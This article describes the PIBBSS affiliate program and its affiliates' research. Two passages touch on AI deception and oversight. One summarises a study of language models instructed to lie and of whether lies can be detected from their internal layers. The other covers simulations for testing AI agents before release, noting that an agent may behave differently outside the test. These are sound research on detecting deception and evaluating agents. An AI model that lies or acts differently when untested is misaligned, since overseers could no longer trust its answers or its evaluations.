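# The PIBBSS Affiliate Program: longer-term support for interdisciplinary AI alignment researchers

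## What the program offers and how affiliates are chosen

The PIBBSS Affiliate Program pays researchers for six months or more to do their own work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. Many of the researchers come from fields such as neuroscience and physics. The non-profit PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which now also goes by Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, runs the program. It announced the program in autumn 2023 and began hosting affiliates in January 2024.

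Nora Ammann, who has a research background in political theory, complex systems and philosophy of science, founded PIBBSS in 2021 with a colleague who goes by TJ. Some of the organisation's own posts give the founding year as 2022, when it ran its first program, a summer fellowship, but the post introducing that program is dated 18 December 2021 on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the LessWrong forum. In its call for applicants, *What can we learn from biological and social systems*, PIBBSS sought evolutionary biologists, linguists, legal theorists and political economists, among others, to spend 10 to 12 weeks on a project with an experienced alignment researcher.

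This approach was based on what the founders call an epistemic bet. In January 2024, PIBBSS described it as the idea that natural and machine intelligence have enough in common that studying the first can help explain important parts of the alignment problem. Ecologists, neuroscientists and lawyers have long studied systems that behave intelligently and that nobody designed from scratch, and some of what they know may apply to AI.

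Three projects from the 2023 fellowship illustrate this. Matthew Lutz drew on his earlier study of collective behaviour in predatory army ants to ask what abilities might emerge in a group of language models that a single, more powerful model lacks. Nischal Mainali took geometric methods that neuroscientists use to study populations of neurons and applied them to interpretability, research that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, worked out how strict liability and punitive damages could make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create, including risks no insurer would cover.

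In its December 2022 reflections on the first fellowship, PIBBSS also warned that natural systems and AI designs differ in ways that can make analogies misleading, and said it was sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it". One fellow later found some of this to be true, reporting in a survey quoted in PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on the 2023 fellowship that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might not be useful for interpretability at all.

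### From a three-month fellowship to a longer post

The 2022 fellowship brought together 20 fellows and 14 mentors for twelve weeks, with a stipend of $3,000 a month. The organisers estimated that 6 to 10 fellows made interesting progress on a promising line of research. Much less of that work was in a form others could read by the end of the summer, and PIBBSS named this as perhaps the main thing to improve. When a reader asked why the organisers' reflections on the fellowship didn't link to the research they praised, the organisers replied that much of it was still unpublished, in some cases because the fellow and mentor were still working on it.

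Six of the 20 fellows arrived with almost no exposure to AI risk, and another ten knew of the subject but not its technical discussions. Despite a six-week reading group beforehand, most of the cohort still had to learn a new field and do research in it within the same summer.

The organisers attributed this only partly to the program's length. They also suspected that academic incentives pushed fellows towards polished papers when a rough forum post would have shared the idea sooner. To remedy this within the fellowship, they added more structure. In 2023 they asked fellows for three progress reports and ended the summer with a public symposium, and afterwards they were "considerably more excited" about the output. So a three-month program could yield more than the first one had.

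The argument for a longer program was that it could help a different sort of person, someone already able to do this research independently who needed time and tailored help to develop their own direction. PIBBSS suggested the idea in the same December 2022 reflections, as an affiliate program of perhaps "6 months or more", but said only that it was worth exploring.

Ryan Kidd of MATS, a larger AI safety training program that places scholars with established mentors, gave some outside support for this reasoning in a comment on the fundraising page that PIBBSS opened in 2024. Kidd argued that people who bridge exploratory theory and experiment, and who sometimes start new lines of research, often take years to develop. An ideal program for them, in Kidd's view, would last 12 to 24 months, while MATS offers 10 weeks with an optional four-month extension. By that standard a six-month affiliateship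 is short, so the option to extend it matters a good deal.

A fellow is usually a newcomer to AI safety who works with a mentor on one project for three months. A handful of the 2023 fellows had no mentor, but PIBBSS set a high bar for this. An affiliate works on a personal research agenda for at least six months and, instead of a mentor, has a contact at PIBBSS who helps with research and strategy. PIBBSS classifies the fellowship as developing talent and the affiliateship as producing research. Several former fellows have become affiliates.

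### Applying

The launch post set a deadline of 5 November 2023 for the first round. In it, PIBBSS said the program aimed to produce research progress that would not otherwise have happened. An affiliate might succeed, for example, by publishing insightful results, testing a neglected idea, joining or founding a research group, or bringing an agenda to the point where it could attract independent funding. The organisers described the program as an experiment that they might scale up or down depending on what they learned.

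Applicants first filled in a written form. Most then had one or more interviews with PIBBSS to discuss their proposed research in depth. PIBBSS might then contact references, and it asked some candidates to complete a work task of roughly two to five hours. The steps could vary with what the organisers still needed to know about each applicant. The 2022 fellowship had used a more uniform process. Of its 121 applicants, about 60 received a work task, about 40 were interviewed and 20 accepted an offer. The affiliate program had only a handful of places and each applicant brought a different agenda, so discussing the research was probably a better first filter than giving everyone the same task.

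PIBBSS looked for a mix of six things:

- scholarly competence in the applicant's own field
- a strong prior understanding of AI risk and alignment
- evidence of good research judgment, or "taste"
- evidence of productivity, including the ability to manage oneself
- a promising line of research
- the ability to benefit *counterfactually* from what PIBBSS could offer

The last criterion, counterfactual impact, is the difference between what happened with the program and what would have happened without it. An affiliateship may change little for an excellent researcher who already has a good salary and good colleagues. This criterion can conflict with the others, because someone with a strong record, sound judgment and a promising agenda is also the person most likely to find money elsewhere. PIBBSS published no weights for the six criteria, and Kidd later urged it to open its selection process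 to outside comment. The organisers said that good researchers in their style had often come from non-standard backgrounds, and they encouraged such people to apply.

PIBBSS normally offered successful applicants six months as affiliates, after which it would review their work for a possible extension to twelve. In exceptional cases, it was prepared to offer twelve months from the start. It said it ultimately aimed to provide a "serious long-term home" for this kind of research, and possibly permanent positions.

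### Pay, support and duties

In 2023, PIBBSS paid affiliates a salary of $5,000 a month for full-time work, with more possible in exceptional cases. Full-time was the default, but PIBBSS would also consider part-time affiliates and people who wanted support while keeping their current research post.

Apart from money, each affiliate had a "point person" at PIBBSS and typically a call with them every two weeks about research and strategy. Affiliates also met every quarter at a retreat with alignment researchers from the wider network. PIBBSS offered to pay for conferences and for the computing power and access to base models that a project required, to find office space for those who wanted it, and to make introductions. It meant to tailor this support to what would help each person most.

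The program offered more engineering help over time. Senior people from theoretical fields often have little experience running machine learning experiments, which PIBBSS described in 2024 as a common bottleneck in bringing them into alignment research. To address this, it paired them with experienced research engineers, as it did for the neuroscientist Adam Shai. There were already signs of this problem in the summer 2022 fellowship. Projects on present-day machine learning systems had the most trouble making progress, and those that did well tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning.

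Affiliates had light duties, which were to submit a quarterly report on their progress and plans, attend the retreats, and take part in the community in good faith. The reports were partly for accountability and partly to help PIBBSS learn what help an affiliate needed. Attending the retreats could be more demanding, because PIBBSS had no single base and accepted people living anywhere, but expected to hold about half of its events in Europe and half in the United States. A prospective applicant in the San Francisco Bay Area who had no valid passport asked whether events in Europe were compulsory, and was told that affiliates were expected at the retreats wherever they took place.

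### Intake, leadership and the terms since 2023

At launch, PIBBSS expected to hire two to six affiliates over the following six months, with a median estimate of four, and planned to take new people roughly every quarter. While choosing the first group in late 2023, it revised the estimate to four to six and appealed for funding, at a cost of about $35,000 per affiliate for six months. The organisers wrote that the applicants had impressed them and that they wanted to make at least two more offers, but lacked the money for salaries and travel. Such a claim is to be expected in a fundraising appeal, but it suggests that money limited the first intake more than a shortage of good candidates did.

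New affiliates were due to start between mid-December and mid-January, with a retreat to introduce them to the program. On 12 January 2024, PIBBSS reported that it was hosting five affiliates. (Its later fundraising page dates the program's announcement to January 2024, but that is the month the first affiliates were in place.) It still had five on 9 April, when it advertised for new staff, and six later in the year, according to the fundraising page. These figures count only the affiliates PIBBSS was supporting at the time, so they don't give the total number of people who have held an affiliateship.

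The same job advertisement marked a change of direction. PIBBSS had started by bringing in people from many fields and seeing what they came up with. With the affiliate program, it began to put more of its resources into particular research ideas that its staff found promising, and it expected to go further that way. In summer 2024 it hired three researchers, Dmitry Vaintrob, Lauren Greenspan and Eric Winsor, to work out technical priorities for the affiliateship and start scouting for candidates. The 2023 call had been open to nearly any agenda in the PIBBSS style, but an organisation with its own technical priorities has more reason to favour proposals that fit them.

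The leadership changed in the middle of that year, when Ammann left to join the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, and took a seat on PIBBSS's new board. PIBBSS's *New Executive Team & Board* named Lucas Teixeira to run research and Dušan Nešić to run operations. Teixeira was already the affiliates' research manager, so the handover probably disrupted them less than a change of director might suggest.

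PIBBSS also said in the April 2024 job advertisement that it would probably rebrand. By February 2026 its home page used the name Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt). The page listed the affiliate program, for "established researchers", alongside the summer fellowship and a newer six-week residency in applied mathematics in London.

The terms had also changed by then. The table compares the launch post with a March 2026 copy of PrincInt's official affiliate page, *Affiliate Program*.

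| | Autumn 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pay, full-time | $5,000, more in exceptional cases | $6,000–10,000, more in exceptional cases |
| Length | 6 months, with review for extension to 12 | The same |
| Knowledge of AI risk | Strong prior understanding | Strong prior understanding, or a genuine commitment to learning |
| Research plan | A promising line of research | A promising direction, but no specific project necessary |
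| Individual help | Research and strategy | Research, engineering and strategy |
| Enrolment | Open, with a deadline of 5 November | Not actively enrolling |

The new pay range works out to $72,000 to $120,000 for a full year, up from $60,000 in 2023. A postdoctoral researcher might have managed on the old rate, but it would often have meant a real sacrifice for a mid-career academic with a family, and PIBBSS says it wants to attract such academics.

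PrincInt changed only a few words of the entry requirement, but the program is now open to people it would have turned away in 2023, including accomplished scientists who have never worked on alignment. The requirement now states that researchers need no previous AI safety experience, only deep expertise in their own area and an understanding of the problem it could solve. Newcomers will again have to spend part of their time learning the subject, as they did in the 2022 fellowship, but six to twelve months and an engineer's help leave more room for that.

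On its 2026 page, PrincInt tells applicants that they don't need a specific project, because it will "match fellows with mentors" and develop projects during the interviews. This is confusing because the same page describes affiliates as working "in a highly self-directed fashion". The sentence about matching refers to fellows, so PrincInt may have carried it over from its fellowship material. Applicants would be wise to arrive with a research direction anyway.

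As of March 2026 PrincInt was not actively enrolling new affiliates. It did accept general applications, to consider when the program next expands.

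## Adam Shai's research on how transformers represent hidden states

The neuroscientist Adam Shai became a PIBBSS affiliate in the program's first months. According to MATS, he earned a PhD at Caltech and spent more than a decade studying the neural basis of intelligent behaviour, most recently at Stanford. His affiliate research is the program's best known, and PIBBSS described the post presenting it as the most upvoted research post of 2024 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

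Shai wanted to know what a language model must represent internally to predict text well. He took a possible answer from computational mechanics, a theory from physics that describes the hidden structure an observer needs to predict a process as well as possible. Two of his collaborators, Paul Riechers and Sarah Marzen, had already published in that field.

Shai started the project on a Lightspeed Grant and continued it at PIBBSS, so the program deserves only part of the credit. PIBBSS paid him, paired him with an engineer, and provided a co-author, Lucas Teixeira. Shai later said that PIBBSS was "probably my best research experience so far".

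### Belief states and the update rule

A hidden Markov model describes a machine that prints a symbol at every step and has internal states that nobody outside can see. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the next symbol and the next state. An observer who knows how the machine works, but sees only the symbols, usually can't be sure which state it is in and can only assign a probability to each state, given the symbols so far. These probabilities make up the observer's belief state.

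When a new symbol x arrives, the observer updates the belief as follows:

new belief = ηT(x) ÷ (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

Here η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. T(x) is a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Take a machine with two states, A and B. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. It emits "1" with probability 0.8 in state A and 0.3 in state B, and the rest of the time it emits "0". Multiplying these probabilities gives the matrix for the symbol "1":

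| | Moves to A | Moves to B |
|---|---|---|
| Starts in A | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Starts in B | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 |

Suppose the observer starts with an even belief, 0.5 for each state, and sees a "1". The entry for A is 0.5 × 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.375, and the entry for B is 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.27 = 0.175. They sum to 0.55, the probability the observer would have given to seeing a "1". Dividing each entry by 0.55 gives the new belief, about 0.68 that the machine is now in A and 0.32 that it is in B.

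A second "1" would raise the belief in A to 0.78, while a "0" would lower it to 0.40. In the opposite order, "0" and then "1", the belief in A would be 0.51. Because order matters, the observer has to update its belief at each step rather than just count the ones.

With two states, a belief is a point on a line, and with three it is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. This kind of shape is called a simplex. Every string of symbols leads the observer to some point in the simplex, and computational mechanics predicts the pattern these points form.

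A belief can contain more than a forecast of the next symbol. Suppose, for example, that a machine repeats the cycle "0, 1, random bit" forever. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that a random bit comes next, followed by a "0". An observer who sees "10" can't tell whether the "0" was the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Both observers give the next symbol a 50% chance of being "1", but they hold different beliefs about where the machine is in its cycle and make different predictions about later symbols.

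### The 2024 experiment

Today's language models are mostly transformers, neural networks that learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. For each token, a transformer carries a vector of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that if a hidden Markov model generated the training data, its belief states would appear in these vectors, arranged in the pattern that the update rule implies.

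Their main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and a vocabulary of three letters. Each state favours one letter but can produce any of them, so the observer never becomes certain of the state. The observer's possible beliefs form a triangle. Each new letter maps this triangle into part of itself, and repeating this produces a fractal, with copies of a shape nested inside copies. Nothing about a string like "ABABCAB" suggests such a figure, so finding it inside a network would be hard to explain as coincidence.

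The small transformer had four layers, a residual stream of 64 numbers and a context window of ten tokens. It was trained only on the letters, without any hidden states or beliefs. After training, the researchers ran every possible input through it and recorded the residual stream at the final layer. They used linear regression to fit a map, b ≈ Wa + c, from each activation a (64 numbers) to the correct belief b (three numbers) for the same input. Such a map can rotate, stretch, flatten or shift a cloud of points, but it can't bend one into a fractal. The mapped activations formed the predicted fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

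With 64 numbers to work from, a regression might find a pattern that isn't there. To check, the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the other 80%, where it did about as well. They also shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, which kept the fractal as a target but broke its connection to the model's inputs. The regression then mapped every activation to the centre of the triangle. Finally, they found that the fractal emerged gradually during training as the model's predictions improved.

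Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because its next-token probabilities are enough to work out the belief. A model that represented only those probabilities would also have passed. The second process, Random-Random-XOR (RRXOR), repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third that is "1" if the first two differ. Many of its 36 distinct belief states give the same next-token prediction, so the prediction alone is not enough to work out the belief.

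For RRXOR, the researchers compared the distances between belief states in the model's representation with the distances between the true beliefs and with the distances between next-token predictions. The R² was 0.95 for the true beliefs (1 would be a perfect match) and 0.31 for the next-token predictions. So the model retained distinctions that made no difference to the next token but would matter for later ones.

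However, the regression could not recover these beliefs from the final layer or any other single layer, only from the activations of all the layers together. Shai and colleagues' explanation is that the last layer can drop any distinction that doesn't affect the next token. The result is still less clean than the one for Mess3, because combining the layers gives the regression several times as many numbers to work with.

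The experiments support the theory well for small transformers trained on artificial data. But the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three tokens, while language models have vocabularies of more than 50,000 tokens. For natural language, the simplex of beliefs would have more dimensions than the residual stream, so a model could hold the beliefs only in compressed form. The researchers had shown that a regression could read beliefs from the activations, but they had not tested whether the model used those beliefs to make its predictions.

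Shai and colleagues presented the paper in December 2024 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

### The hackathon and the founding of Simplex

Shai had first published the result in April 2024, in a forum post with the same title. He and Riechers also announced in the post that they had funding to start a research organisation, Simplex. This was one of the outcomes PIBBSS had hoped for, and it came within a few months of the program's start.

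In June 2024, PIBBSS and Simplex ran a hackathon on computational mechanics with Apart, an organisation that hosts short AI safety research events. One participant, Keenan Pepper, found the same belief geometry in recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one token at a time. Another, Rick Goldstein, set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicted RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. A transformer can therefore predict well without the structure that Shai's team found in trained transformers. Their result is an experimental finding that the theory of optimal prediction doesn't guarantee.

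In an early funding request, Simplex proposed to stress-test its approach, create benchmarks for AI safety and develop a science of AI cognitive abilities. Its main results since then relate to the first and third goals. The Astera Institute now funds Simplex, which has mentored fellows at PIBBSS and MATS.

An early question was how a transformer could compute beliefs at all, since the update rule works through a sequence step by step, while attention looks at all the earlier tokens at once and adds up a contribution from each. In *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how the update rule changes under this restriction and found that it produces a different pattern from the full fractal. According to Simplex's July 2025 progress report, activations after the first attention layer matched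 that pattern well, though not perfectly, and took their final form only after the next part of the network processed them.

The same report covers two other lines of work. In one, the team trained models on tosses of 29 coins with different biases, then tested them on tosses of the fair one. The models' predictions first got worse and then better. The theory predicts this, because a few chance heads at the start shift belief towards the coins biased to heads, and it takes more tosses to correct the mistake. Simplex sees this as a simple case of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt.

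The other line of work dealt with processes that an ordinary hidden Markov model could generate only with infinitely many states. Some of these processes have a compact description in the mathematics of quantum systems, and a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum information, can generate one of them. Networks trained on data from these processes learned the compact description, though they ran on ordinary computers. A network can therefore represent beliefs more compactly than as a list of probabilities over ordinary states.

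In February 2026, Simplex took up the compression problem that the 2024 paper had raised. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on data from five small processes running side by side, with each combination of their outputs merged into a single token. A model would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions to track every combination of hidden states, but only ten, two per process, to track each process separately. The trained models used about 11, and larger models with room for all 242 gave similar results.

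Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are independent once the token is known. When the researchers added noise that broke this condition, the models still used about ten dimensions early in training and expanded only later, when the noise was strong enough to make it worthwhile. This could explain how a language model fits its beliefs into limited space, if the hidden structure of language also divides into nearly independent parts. Fernando Rosas, an affiliate with his own related theory, was a co-author. He also contributed to a follow-up in November, *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), which found similar separation in small transformers trained on data from agents that respond to one another.

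### Tests on larger models

The main test on full-sized language models came in September 2026, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* by Balcells, Lee and colleagues, including Shai and Riechers. The team used six open models with roughly two to nine billion parameters, without further training. They gave each one a prompt of 20,000 letters, all Fs, Qs and Vs, generated by a hidden Markov model. Of the 40 hidden Markov models, 30 were newly designed, so they were unlikely to have appeared in the language models' training data.

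Predictions improved quickly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. A linear regression could then recover the correct beliefs from the activations, with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. These figures probably make the result look stronger than it is. When the researchers replaced the prompts with simpler sequences, in which each letter depended at most on the previous one, the regression still scored surprisingly high for three of the four families of processes. The gap in scores between the real sequences and the simpler ones is better evidence. It appeared for most of the processes and tended to be larger where the theory implied it should be.

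Balcells and colleagues also ran the causal test that was missing in 2024. They changed the part of the activations that encoded the belief to encode a different one, and the model's predictions shifted towards what the new belief implied. Inserting an unrelated belief didn't have this effect. But a belief includes the information needed to predict the next token, so that information alone could account for the shift. The team also chose only processes the models could already predict well, and some of the results were weaker or absent in the smallest model.

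In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026), an independent researcher supported by Simplex, looked for belief states in Google's Gemma-2-9B model as it processed ordinary text rather than strings of three letters. Levinson used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate features, and searched for groups of features whose activity formed a triangle or a similar shape. If such a shape represents a belief, the position within it should predict the next token better than any single feature does. This was true of 5 of the 13 candidate groups and none of the three random groups used for comparison.

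Attempts to steer the model by moving its activations within these shapes gave less clear results, because the scores for random groups overlapped with those for most of the real groups. Levinson called the evidence preliminary. Nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text, so researchers can't compare the activations with the correct beliefs.

Jerpelea (2026), of Columbia University, got around this in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* by adding a hidden state to the text. One language model wrote ordinary-looking prose while a hidden variable with eight values, arranged in a ring, slightly altered its choice of words. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on that prose. A regression recovered the correct beliefs about the hidden variable with an R² of 0.49. Its best guess at the variable's current value was right 58% of the time, compared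 with 76% for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made.

As a control, Jerpelea trained another model on text in which the variable jumped to any other value at random instead of moving around the ring. Its R² on the same test documents was 0.41, so most of the first model's score came from recognising the traces that each value left in the wording, and only about 0.08 came from having learned how the variable moves. The two models did equally well on passages where the variable had not yet changed, which fits this explanation. The results are some evidence that a model tracks beliefs in natural-looking text as the theory predicts, but the effect is much weaker than in the letter sequences.

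## The other affiliates and their research

Shai was one of about half a dozen affiliates in 2024, and the others studied different questions. *An Information-Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs* (Dombrowski and Corlouer, 2024) examines whether language models process lies differently from the truth. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) shows how far one can shrink a simulated world and still use it to test an AI agent. The table covers Shai and four others.

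| Affiliate | Background | Route in | When | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Shai | Neuroscience | Was already working on the project with a Lightspeed Grant | From early 2024 | Belief states in transformers |
| Guillaume Corlouer and Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski | Corlouer: learning theory and interpretability | Corlouer: 2023 fellowship | First cohort, 2024 | How language models process lies |
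| Fernando Rosas | Complex systems | PIBBSS retreat in March 2024 | From 2024 | World models for testing AI agents |
| Clem (forum name clem_acs) | Researcher at Alignment of Complex Systems | Unknown | Probably early 2024 | Unknown |

PIBBSS had six concurrent affiliates by the time it published its 2024 fundraising page, so the table is missing at least one person. It is unclear whether Dombrowski and Corlouer were both affiliates. PIBBSS attributes their project to its first cohort of affiliates, and the two describe it as part of "the PIBBSS affiliateship", which could refer to one or both of them.

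The fundraising page lists affiliates' work together with that of fellows, which can make the affiliates seem to have produced more than they did. Of its five papers, only Shai's and the study of lying came from affiliateships. The other three started as fellowship projects: Gabriel Weil's paper on tort law, one on how agents learn social norms, and one on reinforcement learning as a model of learning across development. The page also names the mathematician Yevgeny Liokumovich alongside Shai and Rosas as a senior academic moving into AI safety, but he was a 2024 fellow.

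Corlouer's 2023 fellowship project was about singular learning theory, which uses the irregular points, or singularities, in the landscape of a model's possible parameters to predict how the model learns. The theory describes an idealised Bayesian learner, and Corlouer wanted to know whether it also applied to stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. According to PIBBSS, simulations of very simple models agreed with the theory when training moved from a regular region into a singular one, but seemed to conflict with it when training got stuck in a singular region. ML Anthology, a bibliography of machine learning papers, also lists Corlouer as a co-author of a 2023 workshop paper on transformers that solve mazes. Corlouer therefore had experience of both AI safety and transformers before the affiliate project.

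Clem has been an affiliate and a mentor at PIBBSS, and led its 2024 fellowship. In a forum comment mentioning these roles, Clem defends "blue sky" research, basic work with an uncertain payoff, arguing that breakthroughs in understanding agency, minds and learning would be valuable. Clem doesn't describe their own affiliate project there. Clem has also written on the forum about why some animals evolve high intelligence, suggesting that one cause may be "deception" arms races, such as corvids stealing food and hiding it from each other. This topic is typical of PIBBSS, but Clem may not have worked on it as an affiliate.

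### How language models process lies

People tend to take longer to lie than to tell the truth, and lying activates brain regions involved in executive function. A common explanation is that lying takes more mental effort. Dombrowski and Corlouer looked for something similar in language models. A model passes every token through the same series of computational layers, so it can't spend longer on a lie, but its answer might take shape in an earlier layer when it tells the truth.

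Dombrowski and Corlouer defined a lie as a wrong answer from a model that gives the right one when told to be truthful, which rules out mistakes that come from ignorance. They told the models to complete unfinished statements, sometimes truthfully and sometimes with a lie. They kept only the statements for which a model managed both. In an example from *An information theoretic study of lying in LLMs*, their summary on LessWrong, the statement breaks off after "is", and the model continues with "Paris" when telling the truth and "Rome" when lying.

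At that last word before the answer, they recorded the residual stream in every layer. They then applied the logit lens, a technique that runs the model's final output step on an earlier layer, as if the model had to answer at that point. This gives a probability for every possible next token at each layer. They measured three things:

- the probability of the token that the model predicts in the end
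- the entropy of the prediction, −Σ p(x) log p(x), which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens
- the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the layer's prediction and the final layer's, which is zero when the two are identical

For example, a prediction that gives 90% to one token and 10% to another has an entropy of about 0.47 bits. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits.

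The main experiment used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, and a dataset called Statements1000. The model settled on true answers sooner than on false ones, and with more confidence. When it told the truth, the probability of its final answer rose in earlier layers and ended up higher than when it lied. Entropy was lower from the middle layers onwards, and the KL divergence started out higher but fell earlier and faster.

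The pattern was similar in two Llama chat models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and with differently worded instructions. It also appeared with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens that learns a correction for each layer. It was stronger on a dataset about cities but much weaker on FreebaseStatements, which was adapted from a question-answering dataset. The models completed these statements truthfully much less often, so Dombrowski and Corlouer suggest that the models were less certain of the truth to begin with. If this is right, the measures would be of little use for detecting lies about things a model is unsure about.

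Dombrowski and Corlouer themselves raise a simpler explanation for the higher entropy. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that has to lie can spread its probability over more tokens. This might also explain the slower convergence, since a model with many acceptable answers is less likely to favour one early on. If so, a model asked to name any European city might show the same pattern without lying. *Entropy-Lens* (2025) describes how models widen and narrow their predictions from layer to layer, and finds that the mix of widening and narrowing depends on the type of task and the output format as well as the model family. Some of the difference between truth and lies could therefore come from the difference between the two tasks.

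Dombrowski and Corlouer call their analysis exploratory. They compared medians and quartiles over whole datasets and ran no hypothesis tests, so the results don't show how reliably anyone could identify a single lie. PIBBSS has criticised interpretability research in general for not trying hard enough to falsify the null hypothesis, and the same criticism applies to this study. The models also lied because they were told to, and a model that deceives someone without being told to might process its answer differently.

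Later research supports the broader idea that lying leaves traces inside a model. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) covers short answers, longer responses and conversations. It identifies model components and activation patterns responsible for lying, along with ways to reduce it. *Iterative refinement stages of lying in LLMs*, a LessWrong post, describes three stages of lying found in models of different sizes and families. Neither finding settles whether lies take more layers to form or whether the cause is just the larger number of wrong answers. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) mentions that entropy-based measures can detect lies, but only as background from earlier work.

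### Fernando Rosas and simulated worlds

Rosas was already an established scientist when he became an affiliate, with more than 125 peer-reviewed articles, a lectureship at the University of Sussex and research fellowships at Imperial College London and Oxford. He told PIBBSS that when he first looked into AI, he saw only engineers trying to "brute-force bigger and faster models" and uninformed policy discussions, and had no idea how to start the work he wanted to do. He found people with similar interests at the March 2024 retreat.

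*AI in a vat* came out about a year later. Its acknowledgments list the affiliateship as a source of support for Rosas, so the paper is partly a result of the program. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also supported Rosas and his co-author Alexander Boyd, and the paper does not indicate how much of the work each funder paid for.

The paper is about testing AI agents in a simulation before releasing them. The simulation has to be accurate, or the agent may behave differently in the real world, but accurate simulations are expensive to run. Rosas and colleagues take their solution from an old thought experiment, in which a computer feeds a brain in a vat the signals it would normally get from its body, and the brain can't tell the difference. An AI agent also has access to the world only through its actions and their outcomes, so the simulation can leave out anything that doesn't affect them.

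They call the exchange the agent's interface. It consists of the probability of every sequence of outcomes y, given every sequence of actions a:

p(y₀, y₁, …, yₜ | a₀, a₁, …, aₜ)

If two simulations have the same interface, no agent, however intelligent, can tell them apart. The designer can therefore choose the one that best suits the test's purpose.

These simulations work like the hidden Markov models in Shai's research, with actions added. The simulated world has a hidden state s. When the agent takes an action a, the world produces an outcome y and moves to a new state s′ with probability κ(y, s′ | a, s). In computational mechanics, such a machine is called a transducer.

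Suppose a robot has a deck of 13 cards and sees only whether the top card is red or black. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the deck. A simulation that tracks the whole deck needs a state for each of the 13! possible orders, more than six billion. Rosas and colleagues point out that the robot can't tell most of these orders apart, and propose tracking only how many red and black cards it has seen since the last shuffle. This takes roughly 13², or 169, states.

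Their shortcut works for predicting the next card only during the first pass through the deck. After that, the cards repeat in the same order, so a perfect simulation also has to store the order of the colours. That takes at most about 16,000 states, still a tiny fraction of six billion.

A general way to shrink a simulation is to merge states that behave alike. Two states can be merged if, for every action, they give the same probabilities for the next outcome and for the next group of merged states. Merging never changes the interface, but it doesn't always produce the smallest possible simulation.

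To see why, imagine four states, A, B, C and D. For any actions and outcomes, the probability starting from D equals the probability from A plus the probability from B minus the probability from C. No two states are alike, so none can be merged. Yet D is redundant, because the simulation could replace it with A + B − C. The weights 1, 1 and −1 add up to one, as probabilities should, but one is negative.

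Rosas and colleagues show that if a simulation with finitely many states has this kind of redundancy, negative weights always make it possible to remove some states without changing the interface. The smaller simulation still gives the correct probability for every outcome. But nobody can draw a state at random with a probability of −1, or say what situation in the world such a weight represents, so the most compact simulation may be one that a human can't interpret. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest simulation that uses only ordinary probabilities, and sometimes any such simulation must be larger than one with negative weights.

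A tester who wants to know what an agent could learn needs a different model, one that uses only information from the past. Rosas and colleagues build it by grouping together all histories of actions and outcomes that lead to the same predictions, whatever the agent does next. They call this model the ε-transducer and prove that any other model based only on the past turns into it once equivalent states are merged. It is therefore the smallest model that an agent could update as it goes and use to predict perfectly. It also contains everything the agent could learn about the world through its interface.

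This extends the theory behind Shai's experiments from observers that only watch to agents that act. An agent can update its belief state by the same rule, except that the matrix depends on the agent's action as well as the outcome. The extension also shows why compactness and interpretability conflict. The process behind Shai's fractal has only three hidden states, but an observer who sees only its output can reach infinitely many belief states. A simulation that only has to produce the output can therefore be far smaller than one that tracks an observer's beliefs.

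The third use of a simulation is to work out how something went wrong. A tester could start from a bad outcome and run the simulation backwards to find when that outcome became likely. This works only if the probability of each earlier state depends solely on the state that followed and the action taken in between. The card-shuffling robot fails this condition, but it would meet it if it could only move cards from top to bottom or from bottom to top, because each order would then have exactly one possible predecessor for each action. For irreversible simulations, a tester can still calculate which starting states were most likely, given everything that happened afterwards.

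The paper is entirely theoretical, and its results apply to simulations that reproduce the interface exactly. Rosas and colleagues leave approximate simulations, which engineers would use in practice, for future work. Someone also has to know the interface before they can compress it. That is easy for a deck of cards, but it is probably the hardest part of the problem for an agent that can browse the internet or write to strangers. Leaving out a single channel through which the agent can affect the world would invalidate the test. For now, the paper is mainly useful in practice for showing testers that they need to decide what a simulation is for before they build it.

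### The 2024 scouting team and later affiliates

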